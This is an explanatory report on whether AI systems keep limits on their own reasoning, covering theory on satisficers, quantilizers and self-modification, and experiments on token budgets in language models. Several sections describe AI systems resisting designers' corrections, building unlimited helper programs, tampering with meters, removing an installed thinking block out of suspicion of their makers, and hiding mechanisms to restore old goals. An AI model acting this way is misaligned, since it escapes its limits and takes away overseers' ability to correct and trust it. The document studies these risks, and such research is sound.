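A satisficer that is banned from modifying itself can still build a maximizing helper, which may keep running after the satisficer has reached a good enough result. An analogy on LessWrong is a very intelligent but lazy person who builds an AI to do a job because that takes less effort than doing it. Similarly, a system that stays within a budget of 1,000 computations could use 100 of them to start a program that runs for a billion, unless its meter also counts the program's computations.

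### The search for a stable alternative

Arbital uses the word "other-izer" for an agent that neither maximizes nor satisfices but still makes sense as a bounded reasoner. Finding one is an open problem. Maximizing is unrealistic because no bounded agent can compute the expected utility of every action. Satisficing is unstable and also wastes value. If one policy is worth 0.98, another is worth 0 and the threshold is 0.95, a satisficer may follow the worthless policy with 3% probability. A "meliorizer", which changes its policy only for one with a higher expected utility, avoids that waste. But becoming a maximizer may count as an improvement, so meliorizing isn't stable either.

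Some agents do have a reason not to become maximizers. One commenter on Armstrong's post described an agent that gets a utility of 1 if the expected number of paperclips is between 8 and 11, and 0 otherwise. The agent refuses to become a paperclip maximizer because a maximizer would overshoot that range. In 2017 Armstrong described a broader class of these agents, which maximize f(E[U]), where f rises over some ranges and falls over others. The agents in *Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs* are similar, since they aim for an exact expected total.

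These agents are stable only in a narrow sense. If the solvent system's target is an expected output of ten batches, it won't build a successor that makes a thousand. But that target doesn't rule out a successor that makes exactly ten and runs a billion computations to check for hostile simulators. To protect a limit on thinking in this way, the designers would have to make the amount of thinking one of the targets.

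Quantilizers, which pick at random from the top fraction q of a trusted distribution, may be stable for a different reason. According to LessWrong, quantilizing is equivalent to maximizing expected utility when an adversary may have made some outcomes arbitrarily bad, provided that the default behavior can't turn out too badly on average. A maximizer that commits to a single outcome is vulnerable to this adversary, so becoming one would not serve a quantilizer equally well.

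The argument can be made more exact. Let U(π) be the estimated utility of a policy, V(π) its true utility and ν(π) its probability under the base distribution. Suppose the designers know that the average error is small:

Σ ν(π) |U(π) − V(π)| ≤ ε

Quantilizing multiplies a policy's probability by at most 1/q, so the average error of the policies it picks is at most ε/q. If ε = 0.001 and q = 0.1, this bound is 0.01. Suppose a policy that builds an unlimited successor appears to have a value of 1 but has a value of 0. Its error is 1, so its base probability is at most 0.001, and the quantilizer picks it with probability at most 0.01.

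This works only if V counts the loss of the limit as bad. If the designers care only about solvent, an unlimited successor that delivers it has no error, and the argument doesn't rule it out. The bound on the error is also hard to establish. Building a powerful optimizer is a good way to score highly on almost any task, so policies that do this tend to rank near the top. If they make up 5% of the base distribution, they can fill half of the top tenth. A base taken from human behavior helps somewhat, because people don't rewrite themselves as maximizers, but they do write programs, so building a successor remains possible. To verify the bound by experiment, the designers would have to run the base policies many times, including the dangerous ones.

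The risk grows with each decision because a removed limit may never be restored. If the quantilizer has one chance in 100,000 of removing its limit at each decision, it has about a 63% chance of doing so within 100,000 decisions.

### Whether exploitation forces agents to maximize

A more general argument, which goes back to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro and to Yudkowsky, implies that no alternative to maximizing expected utility will last. On this argument, agents that don't maximize are open to money pumps, and capable agents won't let themselves be pumped, so capable agents will maximize. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, rejects each part but keeps a weaker version.

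Four axioms link money pumps to expected utility. Completeness requires an agent to be able to compare any two options, and transitivity rules out preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Independence requires a preference for A over B to survive when each is mixed with the same chance of a third option. Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, the agent will trade B for a gamble between A and C when the chance of A is high enough, but not when it is low enough. Bales points out that nobody has found a money pump for continuity. The closest case is an agent that pays a penny to avoid a 10% risk of C, a 1% risk, a 0.1% risk and so on, however small the risk becomes. That may be unwise, but it isn't a certain loss. This matters for probability floors because Kosonen found that some refined versions violate continuity.

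Bales also doubts that a capable agent would rid itself of every exploitable preference. To exploit one, someone has to know about it, want to exploit it and have the means, and such a person could often use fraud or threats instead. Company boards survive ruthless competition even though majority voting can make their preferences circular. Suppose that on a three-member board, Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. The board then prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Presumably this does little harm in practice, or voting has advantages that outweigh the harm.

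Becoming unexploitable also has drawbacks. The effort could have gone into something more useful, such as better financial reasoning, and exact maximization is computationally intractable for a detailed enough model of the world. An agent may not even want its successor to be unexploitable. If the agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a successor with consistent preferences must lack at least one of these preferences. A successor that prefers A to C might pay to exchange C for A, which the original agent would see as paying for something worse.

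Bales thinks some pressure toward approximately maximizing expected utility remains, especially in situations that an agent often meets or where exploitation is a serious risk. This puts little pressure on the solvent system to abandon its probability floor, because in solvent chemistry it would rarely meet traders offering gambles with probabilities on either side of one in a million.

Finally, Bales notes that any behavior maximizes some utility function. An agent that pays a penny each time to trade an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot and the carrot for an apple may value a banana at one moment, a carrot at the next and an apple after that. Similarly, an agent that never gives a topic more than 1,000 computations might place a high value on keeping to that limit. Whether an AI that maximizes expected utility will keep a cap therefore depends on what its utility function covers.

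### What an agent preserves when it can rewrite itself

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) modeled agents that can change themselves at every step. Each action combines something the agent does in the world with a choice of its next policy or utility function. Utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, and the agent discounts future utility by a factor of γ < 1 per step. The results depend on how the agent evaluates its future.

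A hedonistic agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have at that point. It does best by giving itself a utility function that always returns 1, for a total of 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.99, the total is 100. In one example, an AI that plays chess through a text interface finds a bug that lets it change its utility function in this way, so it no longer needs to win to get a utility of 1.

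An ignorant agent uses its current utility function but assumes that its current policy will keep choosing its actions. It is indifferent to whether it rewrites itself, because it doesn't foresee that the new version will behave differently. It may therefore damage itself by accident.

A realistic agent uses its present utility function and correctly predicts that the new version will be in charge:

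value = E[u₁(step 1) + γ u₁(step 2) + γ² u₁(step 3) + …]

Here u₁ is the original utility function, and the new policy chooses all the later actions. The chess AI would now leave its utility function alone, since a version satisfied with any move would win fewer games. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will perform equally well by the original utility function, at least in the situations that actually arise. This holds even if the utility function includes no penalty for self-modification.

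The theorem implies that the agent will keep its goal, but not that it will keep its way of pursuing that goal. Everitt and colleagues give the example of exploration, in which an agent sometimes tries an apparently inferior action in order to learn more. Designers may want the agent to explore, but exploring usually lowers expected utility, so a realistic agent may rewrite itself to stop. It may remove a cap on thinking in the same way if the cap is part of its procedure but not its goal.

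### Limits inside and outside the agent's goals

The search example shows how much a system can gain by removing a limit imposed from outside. With 10^18 at stake and a budget of 1,000 computations, the solvent system has an expected net gain of about 1,000 from the inquiry. With no budget, it expects to gain a billion from finding the right response and lose 500 million on computation, so removing the budget is worth nearly 500 million to it. At 10^15, the system wouldn't investigate even without a budget, so removing it is worth nothing. The system therefore has an incentive to remove the budget only at the high stakes for which the designers installed it.

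Designers could instead write the limit into the system's preferences, so that it assigns a penalty to exceeding 1,000 computations. A realistic agent would then have reason to preserve that preference, but it might still break the limit. If the penalty is 10^12, the system will comply when the stakes are 10^18. When they are 10^22, the inquiry is worth about 10^13, which is more than the penalty, so the system will investigate. If utilities run from 0 to 1, the designers can prevent this by assigning utility 0 to any outcome in which the system exceeds the limit.

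Whether a system keeps its limit also depends on how the preference is worded. A preference against exceeding 1,000 computations of its own may still allow the system to use a helper that runs a billion. If the preference is about the reading on its meter, the system can alter the meter. Everitt and colleagues note that their result doesn't rule out this kind of tampering, because the chess AI might still change the chess program so that it reports wins. Their model also assumes that the agent knows what each modification will do. A system that misjudges an upgrade could lose its limit by accident.

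A limit that the agent wants to keep is also hard for anyone else to change. If the designers discover that the limit excludes a real hazard from consideration and try to correct it, a realistic agent will resist, because the correction makes things worse according to its current utility function. Everitt and colleagues list this as a problem for realistic agents in general.

A system might also adopt a limit because it sees good reasons for one, and the limit then lasts as long as those reasons do. In Neth's coin example, Ann should refuse to look if her chance of overreacting is above one in seven. At one in five, looking is worth about −0.13. If she improves until her chance is one in ten, looking is worth 0.1, so she should look. Likewise, a system that avoids a topic because it reasons badly about it should reconsider once its reasoning improves. The designers would want this if the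 improvement is real, but a system that wrongly believes it has improved would also drop the limit. Limits adopted to save computation are even more fragile, since faster hardware weakens the reason for them.

| Limit | What the agent gains by revising it | What would help it last |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry budget | The value of the extra thinking, which grows with the stakes | A preference against exceeding it that also covers helpers and successors |
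| Satisficing rule | Nothing if its plan is already good enough, though the rule still permits the change; a great deal if its plan falls short | A standard for how much effort to use, as well as for the result |
| Domain-scoped goal | Usually nothing, because it judges the change by the goal it already has | The ordinary reasons for keeping a goal |
| Topic block | Better predictions about anything connected with the topic, and an explanation of the block itself | Agreement with the purpose of the block |

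The domain-scoped goal lasts best, but it also restricts thinking the least.

### Whether a limit covers its own review

Suppose the solvent system may spend up to 1,000 computations on distant superintelligences, but can think for as long as it likes about whether 1,000 is the right number. The value of that review depends on the value of thinking further about superintelligences. With 10^18 at stake in the original question, lifting the limit is worth nearly 500 million computations. If the system sees a 1% chance that a review would justify lifting it, the review could be worth up to five million. The review would also require the system to consider how likely such beings are and what they might do, which is the thinking the limit was supposed to prevent.

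The designers can close this gap by counting the review, and any review of the review, against the same budget. But then a mistake in the limit is difficult to discover. If the system has wrongly grouped a real chemical hazard with the simulation idea, it may use up its 1,000 computations before it can show the error.

Leaving the decision to the operators is probably better. When the system reaches the limit, it could send them a fixed message naming the hypothesis, without arguing for an exception. The operators can then reclassify a chemical hazard in minutes. The message has to be brief because, to argue at length for more time, the system would first have to work out the argument.

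Any such rule will miss some reviews, because general questions can bear on the limit without mentioning it. For example, the solvent system has to decide how to treat small probabilities of explosions and toxic leaks. If it concludes that it should never ignore a small probability when the stakes are high, it has in effect rejected its own cap, even though it was thinking only about chemistry.

### An AI that discovers a block

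*For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation*, a 2024 LessWrong post by the pseudonymous writer Lorec, describes how an AI might come to remove a block on thinking about distant superintelligences. The AI is slightly more intelligent than its makers and has a single limited task. Its makers have given it goals that leave humanity unharmed, but they haven't designed every part of its thinking by hand.

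The AI reads *True Names*, a story by Vernor Vinge in which hackers pursue a villain whose delayed replies suggest his messages come from beyond Earth. It sees a resemblance to its own position, since it has to check that its makers are who they seem to be. People can largely take each other's humanity for granted because they are the same kind of being, but the AI is a different kind. While working on this, it notices that its thinking fails strangely whenever it tries to relate distant superintelligences to its values.

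The AI's makers appear to have installed the block to protect it, and the AI may recognize this. But it also suspects that hostile superintelligences have already taken control of it, installed the block to hide the takeover, and are now posing as humanity. Because it cares about the real humanity, it feels obliged to rule out that possibility, so it removes the block. After that, its defenses against such beings depend on what it works out for itself. Lorec would prefer to give the AI sound defenses from the start, but admits to having no idea how. Lorec also concedes that the post offers only one scenario and that there are obvious valid objections to generalizing from it.

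It is more plausible that the system would discover the block than that it would respond as the scenario describes. A block that interrupts some thoughts and not others leaves a gap, and a system that examines its own reasoning could well find it. How suspicious the system should then become depends on what it believed beforehand. Suppose it gives the hostile explanation a probability of one in a billion before it finds the block. If hostile beings would certainly install a secret block and honest designers would do so one time in 1,000, finding one raises the probability to about one in a million.

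Designers can prevent that increase by telling the system about the limit and its purpose beforehand. The system then expects to find a block whether or not its makers are honest, so finding one isn't evidence against them. But a hostile impostor could send the same explanation, so giving it doesn't bring the probability below one in a billion.

Even a suspicion with a one-in-a-billion chance of being right may lead an agent to remove a block on its inquiry if the agent multiplies probabilities by unlimited stakes. It would then remove the block because of the same reasoning that made the block necessary. An agent with bounded utility would have much less reason to pursue the suspicion, so a block works better as an addition to other protections than as a replacement for them.

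It's also unclear whether removing the block would help. A being that had already taken control might want the AI to stay ignorant, while one that hoped to extort the AI would need the AI to model it. The AI would have to weigh these possibilities before deciding. It could learn little about the first, because a being that controls everything the AI observes can also control what the AI finds after removing the block.

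Openness also has a drawback, because naming a topic can make it harder to suppress, and a full explanation of acausal extortion would introduce the system to the idea. The designers could instead say that they have restricted some speculative topics that are useless for chemistry and might distort its decisions, and name a person it can ask. A capable system could probably guess what they left out, but it would have less reason to try.

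Teaching a system to accept every block would be dangerous too. A saboteur could install one that stops the solvent system from thinking about leaking tanks. The designers could keep a list of authorized limits, described in general terms, and have the system report any block that isn't on the list. The system could then respond to ordinary tampering without first theorizing about aliens.

### Changing goals to deter threats

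An agent may also have reasons to limit itself. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, argue that an AI might change its goals to influence how others treat it. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any goal. Miller and colleagues think competition between powerful agents would weaken the thesis, because an intelligent agent would see the advantage of adjusting its goals.

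An agent might change its utility function so that giving in to blackmail is extremely unpleasant for it. Would-be blackmailers who learn of the change will leave the agent alone. Miller and colleagues identify three conditions that are likely to hold in most such cases: the agent expects to do better by its old utility function if it changes, it cares how others will interact with it, and others can at least partly observe its utility function.

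The last condition is demanding. In the earlier extortion example, the solvent system gets 2 if it gives in to a threat, 10 if nobody threatens it, and −90 if it refuses and the threatener punishes it. Suppose it currently gives in and expects a threat. It considers changing itself so that it always refuses, and p is the probability that the threatener notices the change and makes no threat. The change is worth making if

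10p − 90(1 − p) > 2

which requires p to be above 92%. With human blackmailers, the system could publish its code or let a trusted program inspect it. A distant superintelligence can't inspect anything and has to predict the change instead. If it can't do this reliably, the system does better by leaving its goals alone.

The same reasoning applies to Pascal's mugging. Miller and colleagues suggest that an AI might make itself immune by changing its utility function so that giving in no longer maximizes utility. But by the old utility function, ignoring any one mugger loses utility on average. If a mugger demands 1 unit and threatens a loss of 10^15 units, and the probability of that loss is 10^-12, refusing saves 1 unit and loses 1,000 on average. The AI therefore has a reason to change itself only if enough future muggers would notice the change and stay away.

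These changes limit how the agent acts, but it could use the same method to limit how it thinks, by coming to dislike modeling threateners at all. It would then have the same protection as the system that never models them.

An agent that can change its goals may not be able to trust the change. Only seeming to change would often serve its old goals best, so it might install a hidden mechanism that later restores them. In the story that opens the paper, an AI that once cared only about paperclips comes to care about people as well. It doesn't remember making such a mechanism, but it realizes that its earlier self could have planted false memories, so it uses considerable computing power to search for a hidden mechanism. This resembles the suspicion in Lorec's scenario. A solvent system that had given itself a dislike of some topic might similarly spend a long time investigating why it has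 the dislike.

A series of changes can also end badly even if each looks like an improvement when the agent makes it. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer that form an alliance by agreeing to value both things equally. A third agent, which loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, then threatens war unless they adopt its goals. By their shared goals, the extra thumbtacks are worth more than the lost paperclips, so they agree, and the former paperclip maximizer ends up wanting paperclips destroyed. It could have prevented this by making the first change only on the condition that it would never accept a later one that was worse by its original goals. A system could protect a cap in the same way, though this would also preserve any mistake in the cap.

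The agent would also need to define which demands it refuses. Miller and colleagues compare a player who demands at least $80 of a shared $100, which is close to blackmail, with one who asks for $50 and a barista who won't hand over a latte without payment. An agent that refused all of these would lose trades it wants to make. The solvent system would face the same problem with a supplier who won't ship a chemical until the company pays.

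## How language models behave under limits on reasoning

Developers already limit how much language models think, mostly to save time and money. A reasoning model writes out its thinking before it answers, and the number of tokens in that thinking roughly measures how much the model has deliberated. A token limit is therefore the closest thing in everyday use to an inquiry budget. Software can enforce the limit by cutting the thinking off, or developers can tell or train the model to stay within it. An enforced limit holds whatever the model does, so it is not evidence of whether the model would keep to a limit by itself.

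Computer systems normally enforce limits on programs. Foster (2026) notes in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* that in an ordinary operating system, a program's resource limits come from outside the program and its termination is "never a decision to be weighed". An AI agent makes up its plans as it goes, so it can weigh whether to stop.

### Cutting the reasoning off

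The crudest way to limit a model's reasoning is to stop it after a set number of tokens, whatever it has written. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, 1,319 grade-school math problems from the GSM8K test and varied only the token limit.

| Cap in tokens | Correct answers | Responses cut off |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08% | 100% |
| 128 | 4.85% | 99.1% |
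| 256 | 51.55% | 59.2% |
| 512 | 92.04% | 3.0% |
| 1,024 | 93.18% | 0.2% |

Doubling the cap from 256 to 512 tokens raised the score by about 40 percentage points, while doubling it again added about one. The model's ability was the same at each cap, and its low scores came mostly from running out of tokens before answering. In a separate run with thinking switched on, the model used all of a 256-token cap for thinking, wrote no answer, and scored 8.4%.

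*The Copy Ceiling* (2026) describes the same failure in a reasoning model whose prompts included extra background material. With an allowance of 1,536 tokens and no rule for what to do when it ran out, 42 of 234 responses ended during the reasoning and contained no text. In another set of runs with the same allowance, between 36% and 50% of responses were lost. Raising the allowance to 4,096 tokens, with one retry at 8,192, reduced the loss to between 1.8% and 5.4%.

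A gentler method ends the thinking but leaves room for an answer. At each step, a language model scores every token it might write next. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) describes a version in which a program counts the thinking tokens and, at the limit, sets every score to minus infinity except that of the marker that ends the thinking. The model can then write only the marker, after which it goes on to its answer.

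*Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (2026) tested a similar method on programming tasks, with a limit of 32,000 tokens for thinking and answer combined. For most models, accuracy rose sharply over the first few thousand thinking tokens and then began to level off. Qwen3-8B and two other small models did better with a suitable thinking budget than with the overall limit alone, so some of their extra thinking hurt their results. No single budget suited every model and task. On harder tasks, several models often kept improving at larger budgets, while more reasoning harmed some combinations of model and task.

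A uniform limit also favors concise models. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) tested six models with limits from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens, and with a limit of 256,000 that counted as unlimited. Accuracy fell substantially as the limits tightened, but it tended to fall less in models that used fewer tokens when they could use more. Average use without a tight limit ranged from 4,844 tokens for Gemini 3 Flash to 18,099 for Qwen 3.6 Plus, and this average predicted how well a model handled tight limits better than its accuracy without a limit did. A limit that suits a current system could therefore severely impair a more accurate successor that needs more tokens to reach its answers.

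### Asking the model to stop

Verma also tested limits that were only requested in the prompt, by giving two Qwen3 models math problems and a target number of thinking tokens.

| Model | Tokens requested | Average tokens used | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 256 | 433 | 92.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 512 | 667 | 90.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,024 | 735 | 89.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 256 | 397 | 97.3% |
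| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 512 | 479 | 94.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1,024 | 565 | 96.7% |

At the tightest setting, Qwen3-8B exceeded its budget on 82.5% of the problems. At the loosest, the rate fell to 15.7%, mainly because the model rarely needed that many tokens. Quadrupling the budget lengthened its reasoning by about 70% and the larger model's by about 42%. The budget therefore had some effect, but each model stayed fairly close to the length it seemed to need for the problem. Accuracy hardly changed, and the differences were within the variation between repeated runs.

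Many developers also let users set a limit with a request parameter. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, sent 12,350 requests to seven models through one gateway, a service that forwards requests to different providers. The table gives the average number of thinking tokens the four reasoning models used under each requested ceiling.

| Requested ceiling | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 (thinking version) |
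|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,188 | 1,074 |
| 1,024 | 437 | 116 | 1,555 | 1,321 |
| 4,096 | 575 | 118 | 1,605 | 1,440 |
| 8,192 | 620 | 118 | 1,617 | 1,436 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 never exceeded its token ceiling. For GPT-5.1, the gateway converts the ceiling into a general level of effort, so three different ceilings produced nearly the same amount of thinking. DeepSeek-R1 exceeded the 1,024-token ceiling in 79% of its calls and Qwen3 in 52%. Both averaged more than 1,000 tokens when the ceiling was zero.

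These figures don't show that some models follow limits better than others. The gateway's documentation doesn't explain how providers of open models treat the ceiling, so DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 may never have received it. Claude's average use was so far below its ceilings that they can rarely have limited it. Verma's 256-token request is a better test of compliance, because the number was in the prompt and well below what the models tended to use.

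Models may have difficulty keeping to a budget partly because they have no reliable count of what they have written. *BudgetThinker* (2025) adds special tokens that mark how much of the budget is left. In tests on competition math, the method kept within its budgets better than the alternatives and used most of each budget. ThinkPrune, another method in the comparison, often stopped well short of its budget, which can hurt performance on complex problems. Because a model can comply with a limit by stopping early, a compliance rate means little unless accuracy is measured too.

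### Countdowns and spending caps

Anthropic's earlier Claude models accepted a fixed thinking budget for each request. According to *Extended thinking*, a page in the documentation for Amazon's cloud service, AWS, this was a maximum that the model might not use up. The budget normally had to be smaller than the limit on the whole response. But when the model alternated between thinking and using tools, users could set the budget above that limit, up to the whole context window, the 200,000 tokens of text the model could handle at once.

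Anthropic's *Extended thinking* now describes the fixed budget as deprecated, and Claude 4.7 and later models reject requests that include one. Several of the newest models, including Claude Fable 5.1, accept only the mode that AWS's *Adaptive thinking* describes. With these models, the user can choose a general level of effort but can't set a number of thinking tokens or turn thinking off.

Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a token allowance for longer jobs that covers thinking, tool use and output together. The model sees a running countdown and uses it to decide what to do first and when to finish. The allowance is advisory, and OpenRouter, a gateway that offers the feature, states that it doesn't enforce a hard cap. Anthropic recommends the allowance for tasks in which the model makes many decisions before reporting back to a person.

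A separate feature lets users set a firm limit on the cost of a session. Avilla (2026), in *Budgets*, an Anthropic guide, warns that an unattended agent has no natural point at which to stop spending and might, for example, rerun an unreliable software test until morning. When the agent reaches the limit, the session pauses, and the user can raise, lower or remove the limit. The solvent system similarly reports that it has reached its limit and leaves the next step to its operators.

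Together, these features give the model more control over how long it thinks, while the firm limit applies to the total tokens or money the job uses. The features count usage regardless of subject, so a system with an allowance of 100,000 tokens could use 99,000 of them on the simulation hypothesis and stay within its budget. Capping one class of hypotheses would require a way to recognize that class, which none of these features provides.

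### Training a model to judge when thinking pays

Developers can also train a model to decide how much thought a question deserves. Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, describe a method from 2024 called Rational Metareasoning, which applies the value of computation to language models. In training, each passage of reasoning receives the reward

log P(correct answer | question and reasoning) − log P(correct answer | question) − γ × number of tokens

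Here P is the probability the model gives the correct answer, and γ is the penalty per token. Suppose γ is 0.001 and the logarithms are natural. Reasoning that raises P from 0.2 to 0.8 increases log P by 1.39, which outweighs the penalty if the reasoning takes fewer than about 1,390 tokens. Reasoning that raises P from 0.98 to 0.99 increases log P by only about 0.01, which outweighs the penalty only if the reasoning takes no more than ten tokens. Models trained this way learned to reason briefly about easy problems and at more length about hard ones.

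The reward doesn't depend on the stakes, so it gives the model no reason to think longer about a question with 10^18 units at stake than about a riddle of the same difficulty. The designers of a cap would want the model to treat speculative threats this way. But the method requires questions with known answers, so the model would have to apply a habit learned from checkable problems to speculation about distant superintelligences. It might stop promptly because the reasoning isn't making progress, or continue because the question looks hard.

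More thinking also can't always fix a bad start. Oh and Gobet cite 2025 research in which models that began with a poor approach lost nearly 20% in performance and seldom recovered through further refinement. If the solvent system starts by wrongly assuming that a threat is real, a larger budget may only lead it to elaborate on that mistake.

### Whether longer thinking improves judgment

Deciding how seriously to take a strange hypothesis is more like a judgment call than a math or programming problem, which has an answer researchers can check. Kraishan's experiment tested whether thinking helps models with judgment calls. The models answered 30 questions about management decisions, each in two versions that differed only in a feature that shouldn't affect the answer. In the anchoring questions, for example, that feature was an irrelevant number, which people's answers tend to stay close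 to anyway.

Kraishan scored each model by how far its average answer moved between the two versions, as a fraction of the answer scale, so lower scores were better. If an irrelevant number moved the average from 4 to 6 on an 11-point scale, the score was 0.2. Reasoning models scored slightly higher than comparable models without reasoning. The difference was 0.031, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.010 to 0.074, so it could easily be due to chance. No model's score fell reliably as it used more thinking tokens.

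Instructing the models to restate every number before answering seemed to help more. The irrelevant number then had less influence on the answers to all five anchoring questions, though with so few questions this could also be chance (p = 0.057). The result suggests that designers may gain more by specifying how a model should examine a question than by letting it think for longer.

If extra thinking doesn't improve this kind of judgment, little is lost by setting a short budget for speculative questions. The evidence that it doesn't is modest, since the experiment covered only 30 questions and fairly short passages of thinking. GPT-5.1 never averaged more than 225 tokens on a question, and the highest average for any model on a single question was 3,440. The experiment also didn't measure how often a model overreacts to what it has worked out, the probability that matters in Neth's argument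 for not looking.

### Reopening a settled plan

A token limit ends the thinking on one request, but a model that works on a task for days has many chances to reconsider what it is doing. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (Lucassen, Henry and colleagues, 2024) examines whether better models would be more likely to reconsider commitments that their designers wanted them to keep.

They picture an agent's plan as a stack, with its broadest goals at the top and its immediate task at the bottom. The solvent system might be heating a mixture to test a catalyst, testing the catalyst to make the solvent cheaper, and making the solvent cheaper to do what the company wants. Stepping back means abandoning some of the lower levels and planning again from a higher one.

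Lucassen and colleagues propose a rule for when to do this, called the counterfactual priority change (CPC) criterion. An agent should step back when, and only when, planning again from some level, with everything it now knows, would change what it does next. Following this rule is called CPC-based stepping back. If the catalyst has already failed, for instance, the system should stop heating the mixture. Stepping back too early wastes time working out the same plan again, and stepping back too late wastes time on a plan the agent will drop.

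The rule is dangerous because it also applies to the system's highest-level commitments. Suppose the solvent system is committed to limiting its thinking about superintelligences, but would drop that commitment if it examined it. Dropping the commitment would change what the system does next, so under the rule the system should examine it. Lucassen and colleagues call the other half of this problem preference instability, which means that an agent would choose to change its high-level preferences if it considered them explicitly. An agent with both tendencies could lose its limits just by getting better at revising its plans.

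To measure stepping back, researchers told GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 to solve quadratic equations by factoring and to switch to the quadratic formula only if necessary. GPT-4 then judged where each solution switched methods, a task on which it had been 98.5% accurate with artificial examples. They also interrupted each solution at regular intervals and asked the model whether it should change its approach. A model that followed the criterion perfectly would answer yes only at the moment it switched. GPT-4 became noticeably more likely to answer yes just before it switched, but GPT-3.5-turbo didn't.

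This fits the prediction that more capable models come closer to the criterion, but the measurement was rough. Different wordings of the question produced substantially different answers, and the researchers had no good way to choose between the wordings, so they picked one arbitrarily. They also write that they used only equations that can't be solved by factoring, but both solutions they print are for equations that can. GPT-3.5-turbo correctly factored one of these, 2x² − 32x + 78 = 0, to get 3 and 13, and then recommended trying something else. If many of the equations were like this, the test partly measured whether a model would abandon a method that had already worked.

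A further experiment tested models' preferences among cards in Dominion, a deck-building game. The researchers drew six cards at random, asked the model which card in each pair it preferred, and looked for cycles in its answers. They then asked whether it wanted to remove each cycle. Across 50 sets of cards and six ways of asking the question, GPT-4 had far fewer cycles than GPT-3.5-turbo and chose to remove every one it was shown, while GPT-3.5-turbo kept some of its cycles.

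Lucassen and colleagues conclude that stepping back and preference instability both increase with scale and capability. The card experiment supports the conclusion about instability only in the sense that GPT-4 more readily agreed to change inconsistent preferences when someone pointed them out. Its preferences were more consistent to begin with. That readiness might still matter for a cap. A probability floor exposes an agent to money pumps, as preference cycles do, so a model that removes every inconsistency it notices might also remove the floor. But a model loses nothing by revising its preferences about cards, so its agreement may be a poor guide to how it would treat a limit that its developers had explained and trained it to value.

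The comparison also covers only two models, both released by one developer in 2023. The researchers tested two later versions of GPT-4, but only on a game in which the model repeatedly chooses among three options with uncertain payoffs, a simple test of whether it adapts its plans. GPT-3.5-turbo did worst, but no version of GPT-4 was consistently better than the others, and none reliably settled on the best option.

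### Drifting away from a moderate target

Some limits require a model to keep a quantity at a moderate level over a long series of decisions. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini could do this in four simple simulations. Each model played each simulation ten times, with 100 steps per run. At every step, the model saw the current figures, its rewards, and the full record of its past actions.

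In the simplest simulation with a target, the model had to keep one bodily quantity near a set level while random changes pushed it up or down. At each step the model chose how much to consume, which raised the quantity, and it gained one point per unit consumed. If the quantity was more than ten units from the target, the model also lost ten points for every unit of the distance. Both models mostly succeeded.

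The models often failed when they had to manage two independent quantities. In one run, GPT-4o mini managed both for about 40 steps and then pushed one of them more than 200 units above its target. In another, it began raising its consumption by five units at a time, with occasional interruptions. By step 98 it was consuming 320 units, which earned 320 points, but it lost more than 106,000 points for an excess of 10,657 units. It was given these figures throughout the run.

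In another simulation, which had no target, the model divided up to ten units per step between two stores, with diminishing returns in each. Claude 3.5 Haiku started with a reasonable balance, but in one run it put all ten units into the first store from step 11 onward. The stores ended at 1,076 and 154. Dividing the same total equally would have earned about 337 points instead of 254, before a separate penalty for imbalance. Adding a sentence recommending balance to the instructions improved performance but didn't eliminate the failures.

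In the remaining simulation, which involved harvesting a crop that regrows, neither model found the steady rate that would have worked best. Claude 3.5 Haiku harvested too much, and GPT-4o mini let the crop reach its maximum and then took too little.

These models could follow the instructions, because they did so for dozens of steps before they began to fail. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that they may have fallen back on a general tendency to maximize, or may have begun to copy their own recent actions instead of responding to the situation. The steady increases of five units look more like copying. A copying problem might be fixed simply by giving the model a summary in place of its full history, but that probably wouldn't fix a tendency to maximize.

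Pihlakas and Kuriakose found the failures by reading the records and present selected examples instead of overall rates, so their work doesn't show how common the failures are. Both models date from 2024 and answered with bare numbers, without reasoning at length first. Still, the results suggest that a short trial of a cap could miss failures. A solvent system, for example, might keep its speculation to 500 tokens in each of the first 40 tasks and then start to exceed the limit.

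### Testing a cap against enormous stakes

All of these experiments had modest stakes, such as a math score, a business decision or points in a game. None of them let a model change its own limits or gave it a speculative high-stakes hypothesis. They therefore don't show whether a model would give such a hypothesis more thought as the stakes grew, or would remove a limit that prevented it from doing so.

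Researchers could test part of this with current models by describing the same improbable threat with losses ranging from 10^3 to 10^18 units, keeping the evidence identical, and counting the thinking tokens. They could also let the model raise its own token budget and record whether it does so more often when the losses are larger. If a model thought for equally long in every case, it would at least not be allotting its effort by expected value.

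Such a test would still rely on a story, because no experiment can put 10^18 units of anything at risk. A model that recognized the story as a test might ignore a threat it would otherwise take seriously, or treat the budget setting as part of a puzzle. Current models also can't rewrite themselves as the formal arguments about stability assume, so raising a token limit would be a weak substitute for that ability.
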